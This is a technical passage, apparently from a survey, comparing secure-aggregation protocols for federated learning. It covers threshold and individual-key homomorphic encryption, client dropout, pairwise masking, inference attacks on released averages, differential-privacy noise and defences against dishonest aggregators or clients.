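The threshold protocol took 37.65 s with BFV and 53.03 s with CKKS, so the new protocol is about six times as fast with BFV and eight times as fast with CKKS. Most of the saving comes from joint decryption, which took 28.76 s with threshold BFV.

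The threshold versions gave 20 bits of precision, while the new protocol gave 21 bits with BFV and 30 with CKKS. The extra precision handicaps the new protocol in this comparison, so its advantage at equal precision should be at least as large, particularly with CKKS, which would need only a 31-bit modulus for 20 bits.

CKKS decryption is slow at 80 bits because the software has to reassemble each 92-bit number before converting it to floating point, which requires arithmetic on numbers longer than a machine word. Lattigo's BFV code avoids most of this work, so the slowdown is partly due to the implementation.

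Setup is slower than in the threshold protocol because each client must exchange a polynomial with every other client. With 512 clients, it took 0.28 s at the smallest parameters and 0.74 s at the largest, compared with 0.02 s for threshold keys. Even repeating the setup in every round would add little time.

### Message sizes

An encrypted update is smaller because it consists of one polynomial per block instead of two and its modulus is shorter. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues calculated how many times larger the threshold ciphertexts are for 5 to 100 clients. They express precision as log₂ C, where C is 2t for BFV and 2/ε for CKKS (here ε is the CKKS error), so their values are one higher than the bits of precision used above.

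| log₂ C | Threshold ciphertext size relative to the new protocol |
|---|---|
| 5 | 13 to 16 times |
| 10 | 10 to 12 times |
| 20 | about 8 times |
| 32 to 64 | 4.3 to 6.3 times |
| 128 | about 3.3 times |

The advantage shrinks as precision grows, because both protocols need the same number of bits for the message itself. The ratio approaches 2, which is the saving from sending one polynomial instead of two.

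These are calculated values, and their formula omits the t² term in BFV's condition on q. For 32 clients and 20 bits of precision, that term raises the new protocol's BFV modulus from 31 to 41 bits. The parameters used in the timing experiments, 42 bits against 120, give a ratio of 5.7.

Each client also sends a decryption share, which is one polynomial per block in both protocols. With a 42-bit modulus, the complete upload is 10.5 bytes per parameter, compared with 45 in the threshold protocol and 4 without encryption. For the update used in the measurements, the upload is 172 MB instead of 737 MB, which takes 14 seconds instead of a minute at 100 megabits per second. Clients also avoid a 246 MB download, because they can compute their shares without any part of the summed ciphertext.

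### The 2023 protocol that removed noise by rounding

The shares of zero and the common polynomial a come from an earlier protocol in *Practical Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption for More Flexible and Efficient Secure Federated Average* (Pedrouzo-Ulloa, Boudguiga et al., 2023). In that protocol, clients encrypt in the same way but do not keep their noise. The aggregator rounds each coefficient of the sum b to a coarser scale, and each client rounds a·s_i in the same way before sending it. Combining these values and rounding once more gives the sum of the updates.

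Rounding removes the noise unless a coefficient lies very close to the boundary between two rounded values. When rounding to multiples of 100, for example, 229 and 232 both become 200, but 248 becomes 200 and 251 becomes 300. Such failures are rare only if the rounding step is enormous compared with the noise. Pedrouzo-Ulloa and colleagues required a failure probability below 2⁻¹²⁸ over the whole of training, which adds 128 bits to the modulus, twice as many as smudging adds in the threshold protocol.

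For 32-bit values, they chose a 242-bit modulus for 4,096 clients and 256 rounds, and a 270-bit modulus for about a million clients and a million rounds. Under the conditions of the 2026 protocol, the smaller setting needs a modulus of about 65 bits with BFV and 50 with CKKS.

Despite the long modulus, the encryption took little time compared with training. With 1,000 clients and a model of 486,654 parameters for recognising handwritten characters, aggregation took about 27 seconds of a 10-minute round.

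The 2023 paper also points out that clients could use plain learning with errors, which does not have the polynomial structure of RLWE. Its ciphertexts are normally far longer, because each one includes its own long random vector. If the clients derive that vector from a seed, they don't have to send it, so the traffic stays the same as with RLWE. However, encryption is slower and needs n times as many calls to the pseudorandom function. This option would suit a federation that distrusts the extra structure in RLWE.

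### Conditions for using the protocol

The protocol computes only weighted sums. A federation that wants to multiply encrypted values, for instance to detect manipulated updates, needs a threshold scheme or another multi-key scheme.

As in any RLWE encryption, a client must never use the same a for two messages under the same key. If client 1 changed its input from 3 to 6 in the next round and encrypted it with a = 371 again and noise 0, it would send 729. The aggregator could subtract the earlier 580, get 149 and conclude the input had grown by 3. A client could reuse a if it restores its software from a backup and the pseudorandom function's counter returns to an old value. A federation that restarts training from an earlier model must also continue the counter from its latest value.

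As in the threshold protocol, a client that has to repeat a decryption share should resend the stored one. The fresh noise is so narrow that averaging about a thousand shares with new draws would be enough to remove it, and adding that average to b_i would leave Δm_i − a·r_i with no noise.

A stolen key does more damage here than in the threshold protocol, where one client's key share cannot decrypt any ciphertext. An intruder who copies s_1 and r_1 from a hospital's server can decrypt every update from that hospital that the aggregator has recorded, but not those of other hospitals. Pedrouzo-Ulloa and colleagues suggest changing s_i in every round, which requires no communication. This doesn't help against an intruder who also has the recorded decryption shares, because adding the two messages cancels s_i, and r_i alone is then enough to read the update. To prevent this, the clients would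 have to repeat the setup and delete their old shares of zero. They could do so in every round, since the setup takes less than a second.

A dishonest aggregator has fewer ways to cheat here than in the threshold protocol, where it could ask the clients to decrypt a single client's ciphertext or a doubled sum. In this protocol, the clients compute their shares from *a* alone, and the shares of zero cancel only if the aggregator adds each client's ciphertext exactly once. But the security theorem covers only semi-honest parties, and a dishonest aggregator can still return a false average.

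The cancellation works only if every client takes part. If client 3 drops out in the example, the aggregator has 580 + 571 from the ciphertexts and 372 − 372 from the shares. The total is 151 modulo 1,000, which decodes to 3 instead of 8, the sum of the two remaining inputs. The missing r_3 makes the result wrong, and the remaining clients have to remove its effect before they can decrypt anything.

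## Handling clients who drop out

Both Vigo protocols stop if a single client disappears, for the same reason that they withstand L − 1 colluding clients. Nobody can decrypt an update without the help of the client who sent it, so nobody can decrypt the average without that client either. According to Chang and Li, a client may drop out because its device or network fails, because it decides that the result is not worth the effort of decryption, or because an attacker takes it offline to block the computation.

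A designer can lower the number of clients needed for decryption from L to some smaller k, which allows L − k clients to be absent. But k colluding clients can use their key shares just as k honest ones would. With the aggregator's help they can decrypt every single update, so the protocol withstands the aggregator and at most k − 1 clients. For a federation of 32:

| Clients needed to decrypt (k) | Colluding clients tolerated | Absent clients tolerated |
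|---|---|---|
| 32 | 31 | 0 |
| 22 | 21 | 10 |
| 17 | 16 | 15 |

The last two columns always add up to L − 1, so every absence that the designer allows for costs one colluder.

If every client receives the average, tolerating one absent client weakens privacy less than the table suggests. In that case, 31 colluding clients can already recover the last client's update by subtraction, whatever the encryption. Setting k = 31 gives up protection only against a coalition of that size, which gains little beyond the last client's updates from rounds that never finished. If the average goes instead to an outside recipient, such as a health ministry, the coalition can't do this subtraction, so setting k = 31 does weaken privacy.

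When all L clients must decrypt, a hospital's own key share protects its update however the others behave. If k is lowered to 17, the update's privacy depends on fewer than 17 of the other 31 clients colluding. Any 17 colluding clients could rebuild the secret key and decrypt every ciphertext the aggregator has stored since setup.

*HE-OFT* and *A Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption Approach to Confidential Federated Kaplan Meier Survival Analysis* (2024), which covers the joint estimation of survival curves, describe protocols for any k, but their implementations require every key holder to take part.

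### Splitting the key shares

Decryption by k of L clients usually relies on Shamir's secret sharing. To let any two people recover a secret, the scheme uses a random line whose height at x = 0 is the secret, and gives each person the line's height at a different nonzero x. Two points determine the line, but one point is compatible with every possible secret. For a threshold of k, the scheme uses a random polynomial of degree k − 1 instead of a line.

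Nobody in the threshold protocol knows the collective key s, so each client splits its own key share s_i instead. Hosseini, Chen and Khisti describe this for federated learning in *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption*. Besides publishing its key value as before, each client draws a random polynomial whose value at 0 is s_i and sends client j the value at x = j over an encrypted channel. Each client then adds up the values it has received, which gives it one point on the sum of all the polynomials. The value of that sum at 0 is s_1 + … + s_L = s.

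The running example needs a small change. Shamir sharing involves division, which fails for some numbers modulo 1,000, so the modulus here is the prime 1,009. The key shares are 1, −1 and 1 as before, and any two of the three clients can decrypt:

| Drawn by | Line | For client 1 | For client 2 | For client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 1 + 200x | 201 | 401 | 601 |
| Client 2 | −1 + 300x | 299 | 599 | 899 |
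| Client 3 | 1 − 150x | −149 | −299 | −449 |
| Sum | 1 + 350x | 351 | 701 | 42 |

Suppose client 3 sends its encrypted update and then goes offline. The summed ciphertext is (229, 372), as before. Clients 1 and 2 could find the height of the line at 0 by computing 2·351 − 701 = 1, which is s. The multipliers 2 and −1 are called Lagrange coefficients. They depend only on who takes part, and for client i the coefficient is

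β_i = product of j/(j − i) over all other participants j

The clients do not need to rebuild s. Each multiplies its point by its coefficient and by c_1 = 372, then adds smudging noise:

- Client 1 sends 2·351·372 + 4, which is 826 modulo 1,009.
- Client 2 sends −701·372 − 3, which is 556.

The total is 229 + 826 + 556 = 602 modulo 1,009, and 602 × 20/1,009 = 11.93, which rounds to 12. The sum includes client 3's input even though client 3 has left.

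### Why the participants must be fixed first

The coefficient must be applied before client 1 adds its smudging noise, or the aggregator would multiply the noise too. With the coefficients 2 and −1, the noise would stay small. But if client 2 had gone offline, clients 1 and 3 would need 3/2 and −1/2, and modulo 1,009 the number 3/2 is 506. A smudging noise of 3 would become 1,518, which reduces to 509. That is about half the modulus, too large for the message to be recovered. With a real modulus of 120 bits, most fractions turn into numbers of about 120 bits.

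Hosseini and colleagues therefore have each client apply its coefficient before adding the noise, so that the noise keeps its original size. Each client must then know who else is taking part, so the aggregator asks which clients are online, selects k of them and sends out the coefficients. If one of the k drops out before sending its decryption share, the remaining shares cannot be used with any other group, and the clients must start the decryption again. Repeating it with a different group could let an attacker combine shares from both groups to cancel the smudging noise, as described earlier.

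Other constructions keep the coefficients harmless without fixing the group. Chang and Li review two by Boneh and others:

- Enlarging the modulus leaves room for the multiplied noise, but the modulus grows with N·(N!)³ for N parties. For 32 clients that factor alone is about 358 bits long.
- A different sharing method has only small coefficients, but the amount of key material per party grows roughly as N^4.2.

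In *Secure Linear Aggregation Using Decentralized Threshold Additive Homomorphic Encryption For Federated Learning*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion about the two approaches. They judged that schemes giving each user many shares require too much communication, and they noted that a larger modulus also requires a larger polynomial degree.

In the attack mentioned earlier, a dishonest aggregator submits one client's ciphertext for decryption instead of the sum. If all L clients must take part in decryption, the target has to help. If only a smaller number k are needed, the aggregator can choose k others. A consistency check among the clients does not reliably prevent this, because the target may already have dropped out. Tian and colleagues propose recording the ciphertexts on a blockchain, where a program checks the aggregator's work.

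### What Hosseini and colleagues proved and measured

Hosseini and colleagues allow at most k − 1 semi-honest parties, counting the server as one, so the coalition can be k − 1 clients, or the server and k − 2 clients. The server holds no point on the curve, so the sharing itself would also be secure against the server and k − 1 clients together, which is the bound Chang and Li use.

Their condition on the smudging noise is too weak by a factor of k. It compares the ciphertext noise with the combined smudging noise of all k decrypting clients, but a coalition can subtract its own members' noise. If only one of the k clients is honest, that client's noise alone has to hide the ciphertext noise, as in the proof for the all-L protocol.

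In tests with up to 200 clients, each holding 4,000 vectors of 200,000 integers, the protocol's running time per round grew linearly with the number of clients. Decryption required three quarters of the clients. Pairwise masking, the method described below, was faster in small groups but much slower in large ones because its running time grew quadratically.

They also trained a small image classifier with about 600,000 parameters on handwritten digits, using eight clients, any four of which could decrypt together. A training step took 12.3 seconds, compared with 2.1 seconds without encryption, and accuracy fell from 96.3% to 95.4%, partly because the clients rounded their gradients to whole numbers. Compressing the gradients by a factor of 75 before encryption reduced the step to 2.9 seconds, with 94.5% accuracy. The compression multiplies the gradient by a random matrix, so adding compressed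 gradients gives the same result as compressing their sum, and the aggregator can add them under encryption.

These timings are too favourable because the aggregation tests used a 60-bit modulus, which is too small for the usual smudging factor of 2⁶⁴. With 128 clients, 96 of them decrypting, and 20 bits of precision, the modulus would need about 124 bits, which would roughly double the traffic.

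**Clients who join later.** Hosseini and colleagues also describe how k existing clients can give a newcomer a point on the curve, but the procedure is unsafe as they state it. In the example, client 4 needs the height at x = 4. Client 1 sends it −2·351, client 2 sends 3·701, and client 4 adds the two to get 1,401, or 392 modulo 1,009. Because the multipliers −2 and 3 are public, client 4 can divide by them to obtain 351 and 701, and then compute s = 1. Any newcomer can therefore learn the secret key while following the protocol. The helpers can prevent this by first adding shares of zero to their messages, as in the individual-key protocol, so that the newcomer learns only the total.

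### Choosing the participants after they respond

Chang and Li's method of encrypting shares and noise separately also removes the need to fix the group of clients in advance. The aggregator can wait to see whose messages arrive and then calculate the coefficients for that group. Any k clients can carry out the final joint decryption, even if some of them missed the previous step.

Earlier methods with this flexibility made clients share noise as long as the message, so each client's communication grew as N·K for N parties and a message of length K. In Chang and Li's method, clients share only short keys, and communication grows as N + K. With 1,000 parties, it ran 3.83 to 15.4 times as fast as the earlier methods.

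In *Mario*, Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu give the key shares to a small group of stable servers instead of the clients. A client encrypts its update under the servers' public key, sends it and can then go offline, so any number of clients can drop out. If decryption requires t of the n servers, up to n − t servers can also fail.

*Mario* is also designed to protect against malicious parties. The servers check that they are decrypting a genuine sum, and clients prove that their inputs lie within the permitted range. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, it ran 3.4 times as fast as Elsa, a two-server system, and 283 times as fast as Prio+, another multi-server system.

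The drawback is that t colluding servers can read everything, and a hospital without a server has no key share with which to stop them. Hospitals regain that control if each runs one server and decryption requires all the servers. This is the all-L protocol with each hospital's key share on a different machine from the one that trains the model. A hospital whose training has crashed can then still help decrypt the others' average, because the protocol needs every client's decryption share but not every client's update.

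### Pairwise masking

In 2017, Bonawitz and others at Google designed the best-known method for private averaging on phones. It uses random numbers that cancel in the sum, rather than homomorphic encryption. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret seed through a key exchange and expands it into a long list of pseudorandom numbers, called the mask. One client adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts the mask from its own.

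In this example, clients 1, 2 and 3 hold the inputs 3, 5 and 4, and arithmetic is modulo 100. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 40, clients 1 and 3 share 25, and clients 2 and 3 share 70.

- Client 1 sends 3 + 40 + 25 = 68.
- Client 2 sends 5 − 40 + 70 = 35.
- Client 3 sends 4 − 25 − 70, which is 9 modulo 100.

The sum is 112, or 12 modulo 100.

If client 3 drops out before sending its number, the aggregator has 68 + 35 = 103 and cannot cancel the masks 25 and 70. To prepare for this, each client splits the private key it uses to derive its seeds into Shamir shares and gives one share to every other client. If any k of the remaining clients send the aggregator their shares of client 3's key, it can reconstruct the key, recompute both masks, and get 103 − 25 − 70 = 8, the sum of the remaining inputs.

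This recovery would expose the input of a client that was only slow. If client 3's message, 9, arrives late, the aggregator already knows its pairwise masks and can compute the input as 9 + 25 + 70 = 104, which is 4 modulo 100. Each client therefore adds another mask that it shares with nobody, and splits the seed for this mask into Shamir shares too. If client 3's own mask is 33, its late message is 42, and removing the pairwise masks leaves 37, which reveals nothing about the input.

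At the end of the round, the survivors send the aggregator shares of each client's own mask if that client's update arrived, or shares of its private key if it did not. They must never send both for the same client. If a client sends its masked update and then drops out, the update still counts in the sum, because the survivors' shares are enough to remove the client's own mask.

As in the table at the start of this section, the semi-honest protocol withstands a coalition of the aggregator and k − 1 clients, but k clients hold enough shares to unmask anyone. This does less damage than it would with threshold encryption, because the clients generate new keys in every round, so the coalition can unmask updates only from rounds in which it included k clients.

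Each round has four exchanges with the aggregator, which carry the public keys, the encrypted Shamir shares, the masked updates and the shares for unmasking. Only the masked update is large. Each of its values needs just enough bits to hold the sum, so for 20 bits of precision a client sends 2.5 bytes per parameter, or 41 MB for the Vigo team's test update of 16,384,000 parameters.

Most of the computation is in generating the masks. With 32 clients, each client has to produce 32 masks of 41 MB, or 1.3 GB of pseudorandom numbers, which takes a modern processor seconds. With 1,000 clients, each has to produce 41 GB. If 250 of the 1,000 drop out before sending their updates, the aggregator must recompute 250 × 750 pairwise masks, about 7.7 TB. The individual-key protocol avoids this growth by reusing one short share of zero per client.

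Several later protocols reduce the cost for large groups:

- SecAgg+, by Bell and others (2020), arranges the clients in a random network in which each exchanges masks with only a few neighbours. The number of neighbours grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. A client is safe only if not too many of its neighbours collude, so the protocol withstands a limited fraction of corrupted clients and cannot withstand L − 1.
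- Flamingo (2023) needs only one setup for many rounds, and a small committee of clients helps to remove the masks. Nguyen and colleagues object that a set of parties fixed in advance must take part in generating the keys, which is difficult if the population of clients keeps changing.
- Willow and *OPA* also depend on a committee. In *OPA*, each client sends its messages only once per round, so dropping out afterwards has no effect.

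With a committee, the threshold applies to its members instead of all clients. If the committee is chosen at random from thousands of phones, a corrupted minority of the phones is unlikely to dominate it. In a federation of ten hospitals, a committee would only reduce the number of institutions that have to collude.

### Repeating the setup in every round

A federation can also require decryption only from all the clients online in a given round. These clients run the setup, encrypt and decrypt together, while the rest wait for the next round. The protocol then withstands a coalition of all but one of the participating clients, though changing the participants between rounds introduces a separate leak.

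Morona-Mínguez and colleagues suggest repeating the setup to extend their individual-key protocol to devices that come and go. The setup is fast enough for this, and its traffic is small. At the smallest parameters, a polynomial takes about 11 KB, so each client sends 0.3 MB in a group of 32 and 5.5 MB in a group of 512. Total traffic grows quadratically with the number of clients, reaching 2.8 GB for 512.

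Hosseini and colleagues compared this option with their k-of-L protocol, using threshold keys for both. Repeating the setup was faster in short training runs and slower in long ones, because the k-of-L protocol takes longer to set up but needs only one setup. The setup also takes up a smaller share of the total time when updates are longer. Hosseini and colleagues used vectors with 200,000 entries, whereas the Vigo measurements used 16 million.

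Running a new setup every round does not help when a client drops out mid-round, because the remaining clients must start again without it. If each client fails independently in 1% of rounds, ten hospitals complete about 90% of rounds at the first attempt, and 32 hospitals complete about 72%. With 1,000 phones, only about one round in 23,000 succeeds at the first attempt, so restarting is impractical.

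A restart can also expose the missing client's input if its messages arrive late. Suppose client 3 falls silent, and clients 1 and 2 restart without it and get a total of 8. If clients 1 and 2 had already released their decryption shares for the abandoned attempt, and client 3's messages from that attempt then reach the aggregator, the aggregator can also decode the old total of 12. The difference between the totals is client 3's input, 4.

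Clients can largely prevent this by releasing decryption shares only after the aggregator confirms that every ciphertext has arrived. If one is missing, they abandon the attempt without releasing any shares, and the ciphertexts stay unreadable. This is a reason to keep the separate keys s_i in the individual-key protocol, even if the aggregator is allowed to see every average. Without them, a client's single message would complete the old sum as soon as it arrived.

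If a client disappears after all the ciphertexts have arrived, the others should wait for its decryption share. Restarting without that client would be dangerous, because it may already have sent the share.

### Institutions and phones

The options compare as follows for 32 clients and 20 bits of precision. The figures for k-of-L decryption are for a client that both encrypts and decrypts.

| Method | Upload per parameter | Colluding clients tolerated | Absences tolerated during a round |
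|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold encryption, all decrypt | 45 bytes | 31 | 0 |
| Threshold encryption, k = 22 | 45 bytes | 21 | 10 |
| Individual keys | 10.5 bytes | 31 | 0 |
| Pairwise masking, k = 22 | 2.5 bytes | 21 | 10 |

Ten hospitals with permanent connections rarely lose a participant for long, so they can require all ten to take part in decryption and wait a few minutes if a server has to restart. If one member is often unreachable, a threshold of k = 9 lets the others decrypt without it, with almost no loss of privacy when all members receive the average. The individual-key protocol can also handle planned absences, such as weekend maintenance, by running a new setup.

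If the hospitals only need a sum, pairwise masking deserves more attention than the literature on homomorphic encryption gives it. With k = L, it also withstands L − 1 colluding clients and uses about a quarter of the individual-key protocol's bandwidth. With 32 clients, the masks take little time to compute. However, the aggregator sees the sum when it removes the last masks, and the clients must exchange new keys and shares in each round. Encryption is better if the hospitals want to hide the average from the aggregator or, with threshold keys, to compute more than a sum.

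Phones drop out constantly and may never return, so a protocol that needs every participant won't work. Their bandwidth is also limited. For a model of one million parameters, a phone uses 45 MB per round with threshold encryption and 2.5 MB with masking. Masking among a few neighbours, or using a committee or group of servers that stays online, suits phones better, but privacy then depends on a limit to how many neighbours, committee members or servers collude.

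## What the guarantee leaves exposed

All of these protocols release the average, and input privacy does not limit what the average reveals. The security proofs also assume that the parties follow the protocol. An attacker therefore does not need to break the encryption and can instead analyze the averages or deviate from the protocol.

### What one average reveals

*Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tests an assumption made in many federated learning papers, that a client's update is safe once it is part of a large sum. In the test, a server follows the protocol, sees only the sum from a single round, and must decide which of two candidate updates a particular client sent. It first simulates local training 25,000 times on similar data to estimate what the other clients' updates should add up to. It then subtracts each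 candidate from the real sum and picks the one that leaves the more plausible remainder.

The experiments used 60, 70 or 90 clients and two small classifiers, with 210 and 7,850 parameters. With the smaller model, the server could keep both error rates (mistaking the first candidate for the second, and the reverse) as low as 0.5% at the same time. It did better with the larger model. Going from 60 clients to 90 made little difference.

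The two candidates were the pair that the server could most easily tell apart among thousands of simulated updates, so the result applies more to unusual clients than to typical ones. A hospital with unusual patients may be such a client.

The other clients' updates act as noise, but every parameter gives the server another clue. Let Δ_s be the distance between the two candidates, measured in standard deviations of that noise. If the noise is roughly Gaussian, the server can hold both error rates at Φ(−Δ_s/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d parameters and n other clients, Ngo and colleagues show that in the worst case

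Δ_s ≥ 2·√(d/n)

With 210 parameters and 59 other clients, Δ_s is at least 3.8, which gives error rates of 3% or less. With 7,850 parameters, Δ_s is at least 23, and the server almost never errs. Most models have far more parameters than a federation has clients.

Data can also be reconstructed from an average, as Shrikanth and colleagues showed with other clients' sentences. A federation that adds no protection can at least attack its own result before releasing it. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes such a test for patterns computed jointly from several institutions' donors. The attacker measures how much of a donor's profile the released patterns fail to reproduce, which tends to be less for donors whose data went into the computation. *FPLIER* (2026), a federated method for finding biological pathways, also relies on secure aggregation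 and on experiments to find settings that appear safe. Passing such a test shows that one attack failed, which is much weaker than a bound on all attacks.

### Subtracting one round from another

In the example of a round restarted without client 3, subtracting the second total, 8, from the first, 12, revealed that client's input, 4. The same subtraction works between two ordinary rounds if client 3 misses the second. Client 1 can do it alone, whereas in a single round it would need client 2's help.

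The subtraction is exact only if the other inputs stay the same. This happens when a federation recomputes a statistic from the same records after one hospital has left. In training, each round starts from a new model, so the updates change. If clients 1 and 2 send 4 and 5 in the second round, the sum is 9 and the attacker gets 3 instead of 4.

Over many rounds the attacker can average out such errors. As a simple model, suppose each client's update is a constant part plus a fluctuation with standard deviation σ that is independent from round to round. With ten clients, subtracting the total of one round without client 3 from the total of one round with it gives client 3's constant part with an error of about 4.4σ. With 100 rounds of each kind, the error falls to 0.44σ. Real updates also drift as the model improves, which makes the attack harder.

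In *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023), Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz train a linear detector for some property, such as the presence of a particular record in a client's data. The detector's output on the sum of the updates equals the sum of its outputs on the individual updates. The attacker applies a new detector in each round and then solves for each client's contribution. This gave more accurate membership inference than trying to recover the full updates first. The attack is passive, so the other clients cannot notice it.

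All these methods treat each round as an equation whose coefficients represent which clients took part and with what weight. If every client takes part in every round with the same weight, the coefficients never change, and the attacker can determine only the sum. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), on joint training by pharmaceutical companies, relies on this. A participant may find out that a company trained on a certain compound but cannot tell which one, as long as all the companies join every round.

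Changing the public weights creates new equations, just as changing the participants does, so a federation of institutions should keep both fixed for as long as it can. If members have to leave, it is better for two to leave together, because subtraction then gives only the sum of their updates.

*Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning* (Zhang, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) describes a related subtraction in MicroSecAgg, a protocol in which a client adds the same secret mask to its update in every round. Subtracting two masked updates would cancel the mask. However, the client sends each masked update only as the exponent of a group element, with a new base in each round. The subtraction therefore requires exponents that the protocol's messages do not directly provide.

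### Adding noise before encryption

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from the average, whatever method they use. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two inputs x and x′ that differ only in the protected item and any set E of possible results,

P[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The protected item can be a single record or a client's whole update. If ε and δ are small, every result is almost equally likely with either version of the item.

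The usual method is to add Gaussian noise to every parameter. Let σ be its standard deviation and D the greatest distance that a change in the protected item can move the update. The formula that Ngo and colleagues extend to correlated noise is then

δ = Φ(D/(2σ) − εσ/D) − e^ε · Φ(−D/(2σ) − εσ/D)

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives σ = 3.73·D.

Each client can add part of this noise to its update before encrypting it, so that nobody sees the sum without noise. But a coalition knows its own members' noise and can subtract it. Only the honest clients' noise counts, and if there are H of them, each must add noise of standard deviation 3.73·D/√H. For 32 clients and a plain average:

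| Assumption | Honest clients | Noise each client adds | Noise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 clients may collude | 1 | 3.73·D | 0.66·D |
| A minority may collude | 17 | 0.90·D | 0.16·D |
| No client colludes with the aggregator | 32 | 0.66·D | 0.12·D |

Under the assumption in the first row, each client adds as much noise as it would need to publish its update unencrypted. Assuming an honest majority instead cuts the noise in the average to a quarter. The assumption used to set the noise does not have to match the encryption threshold, so a federation can require all 32 clients for decryption and set the noise for an honest majority. If 31 clients then collude, the remaining client still has differential privacy, but with ε of about 4.9 instead of 1.

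Whether the noise is small enough to train a model depends on D. Suppose a hospital has 3,000 records and a model with a million parameters. It limits each record's gradient to Euclidean length 1 and sends the mean. Replacing one record moves the mean by at most 2/3,000, so D is 0.00067. The mean has length at most 1, which is 0.001 per parameter if it is spread evenly. The noise in the average is 0.00044 if 31 clients may collude and 0.00011 with an honest majority, both smaller than this 0.001 signal.

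Training takes many rounds, and each one reveals more. If the hospital uses all its records in each of 1,000 rounds, the noise must be about 32 (√1,000) times as wide to keep the same total ε. The noise is then 0.014 or 0.0034 per parameter, well above the signal in any single round. Some of the noise averages out over the rounds. The federation could also accept a larger ε or train for fewer rounds.

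Protecting a client's whole update is much harder because D increases 3,000-fold to 2. With 32 clients, the noise would overwhelm a model of this size.

### Using the CKKS error as privacy noise

With BFV, the clients must generate any noise meant to limit inference from the average, and reserve part of the plaintext modulus t for it. CKKS already returns an average with a random error. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues suggested in 2024 that this error could give extra protection against inference, and noted that in an averaging protocol it does not depend on the clients' updates.

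In *Differential Privacy for Free?*, Ogilvie (2023) identified the dependence of encryption noise on the data as a critical barrier to privacy. She proved new differential privacy results that account for this dependence and applied them to ridge regression, a simple statistical model, trained by gradient descent. The privacy budget ε was about 2 after 50 iterations. This proof of concept covers one computation with multiplications and does not provide a guarantee for federated averaging, although averaging should be an easier case.

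At ordinary settings, the CKKS error is much too small to supply the noise that the average needs. In the threshold protocol with 32 clients and 20 bits of precision, the error in the average is at most 2⁻²⁰. Its standard deviation is far smaller, roughly 3 × 10⁻⁸, because the errors of 32 clients rarely all reach their maximum with the same sign. The example with 31 colluding clients needs noise with a standard deviation of 0.00044 in a single round, about 15,000 times as much. The designer could raise the error to about that level by lowering the scale by 14 bits, which would also shorten the modulus by 14 bits and save bandwidth.

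Much of a proof for the threshold protocol already exists. The simulator needs the average only as Δm* plus one honest client's smudging noise. If the trusted party releases only this noisy value, the coalition's view can be simulated from it, up to the small advantage in the security bound, and the Gaussian formula applies. The Vigo papers do not take this step. In 2026, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues still described formal guarantees from CKKS noise only as a possibility. In their individual-key protocol, the same fresh noise also protects the shares of zero, so a proof would have to show that it can protect them and provide the formal guarantee at the same time.

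### An aggregator that cheats

A dishonest aggregator can ask the clients to decrypt one client's ciphertext instead of the sum, and in the threshold protocol the clients cannot tell from c_1 alone which one they are decrypting. *TAPFed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists isolation and replay attacks among the weaknesses of homomorphic encryption with a single aggregator. Its protocol spreads the work over several aggregators and tolerates a limited number of malicious ones.

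*HE-OFT* estimates that, with its narrow smudging noise and ten decrypting parties, about 500,000 decryptions of the same ciphertext would expose the key.

To make sure that they are decrypting the sum, the clients could download all the encrypted c_1 parts and add them up, which took 7.6 GB per client in the earlier example. A random check needs only a few bytes:

1. The aggregator sends every client the summed c_1.
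2. The clients then agree on a random seed, which the aggregator must not be able to predict, and expand it into one multiplier for each coefficient.
3. Each client multiplies its own c_1 by the multipliers, adds up the products modulo q, and publishes the result with a signature.
4. Each client does the same calculation on the summed c_1 and compares the result with the total of the published numbers.

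With a 120-bit modulus, each client publishes 15 bytes plus the signature. If q is the product of two 60-bit primes, a wrong sum passes with probability about 2⁻⁶⁰. The published numbers reveal nothing new, since anyone could compute them from the ciphertexts. To check the average as well, the clients would need to receive the summed c_0 and repeat the procedure.

This check works against a dishonest aggregator if all clients are semi-honest. It fails if a client helps the aggregator to cheat. Suppose client 2 waits for the other ciphertexts and then submits (172, −371), the negative of client 3's ciphertext. The correct sum is now

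(−220, 371) + (172, −371) + (−172, 371) = (−220, 371)

A client that deviates from the protocol can construct its ciphertext from the other clients' ciphertexts so that the sum equals client 1's ciphertext. The clients then decrypt client 1's input even though the aggregator has added everything correctly. To prevent this, every client must prove in zero knowledge that it knows the value and the randomness inside its ciphertext, and the proof must be tied to its identity so that nobody can adapt another client's proof. An update of 16,384,000 parameters would need such proofs for 2,000 ciphertexts per client in every round. The individual-key protocol resists this attack because client 1's share of zero would remain in the sum.

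A dishonest aggregator can also tamper with the model instead of the ciphertexts. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) describe an attack in which the server sends different models to different clients. The target gets a normal model, and the others get one with a layer that they cannot train, so their gradients for that layer are zero. The sum of the gradients for that layer is then the target's gradient. The attack works with any number of clients, and even a perfect aggregation protocol does not prevent it, because the protocol still correctly adds the inputs it receives.

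In the encryption protocols, the aggregator benefits from the manipulation only if it receives the average or colludes with a client that does. The clients can detect the manipulation by comparing a short hash of the model before they train. In the individual-key protocol, they could also include this hash when they generate the public polynomial a. Clients with different models would then use different polynomials, so the shares of zero would not cancel and decryption would return meaningless values.

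### Clients that send poisoned updates

A single client can set the average to any value. If two clients send 3 and 5, the third can make the average 100 by sending 292. An aggregator that saw the inputs would notice the 292, but encryption hides it. A range check that forces every input to lie between 0 and 10 stops the third client from raising the average above 6, but a client can still use small, well-chosen changes to train unwanted behaviour into the model.

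Karakoç, Küpçü and Önen, in *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning*, compare eight earlier single-server protocols. Only two check both the range of the inputs and the correctness of the sum, and neither checks the sum against a fully malicious server. The researchers then propose three new protocols, the last of which allows every party to be malicious.

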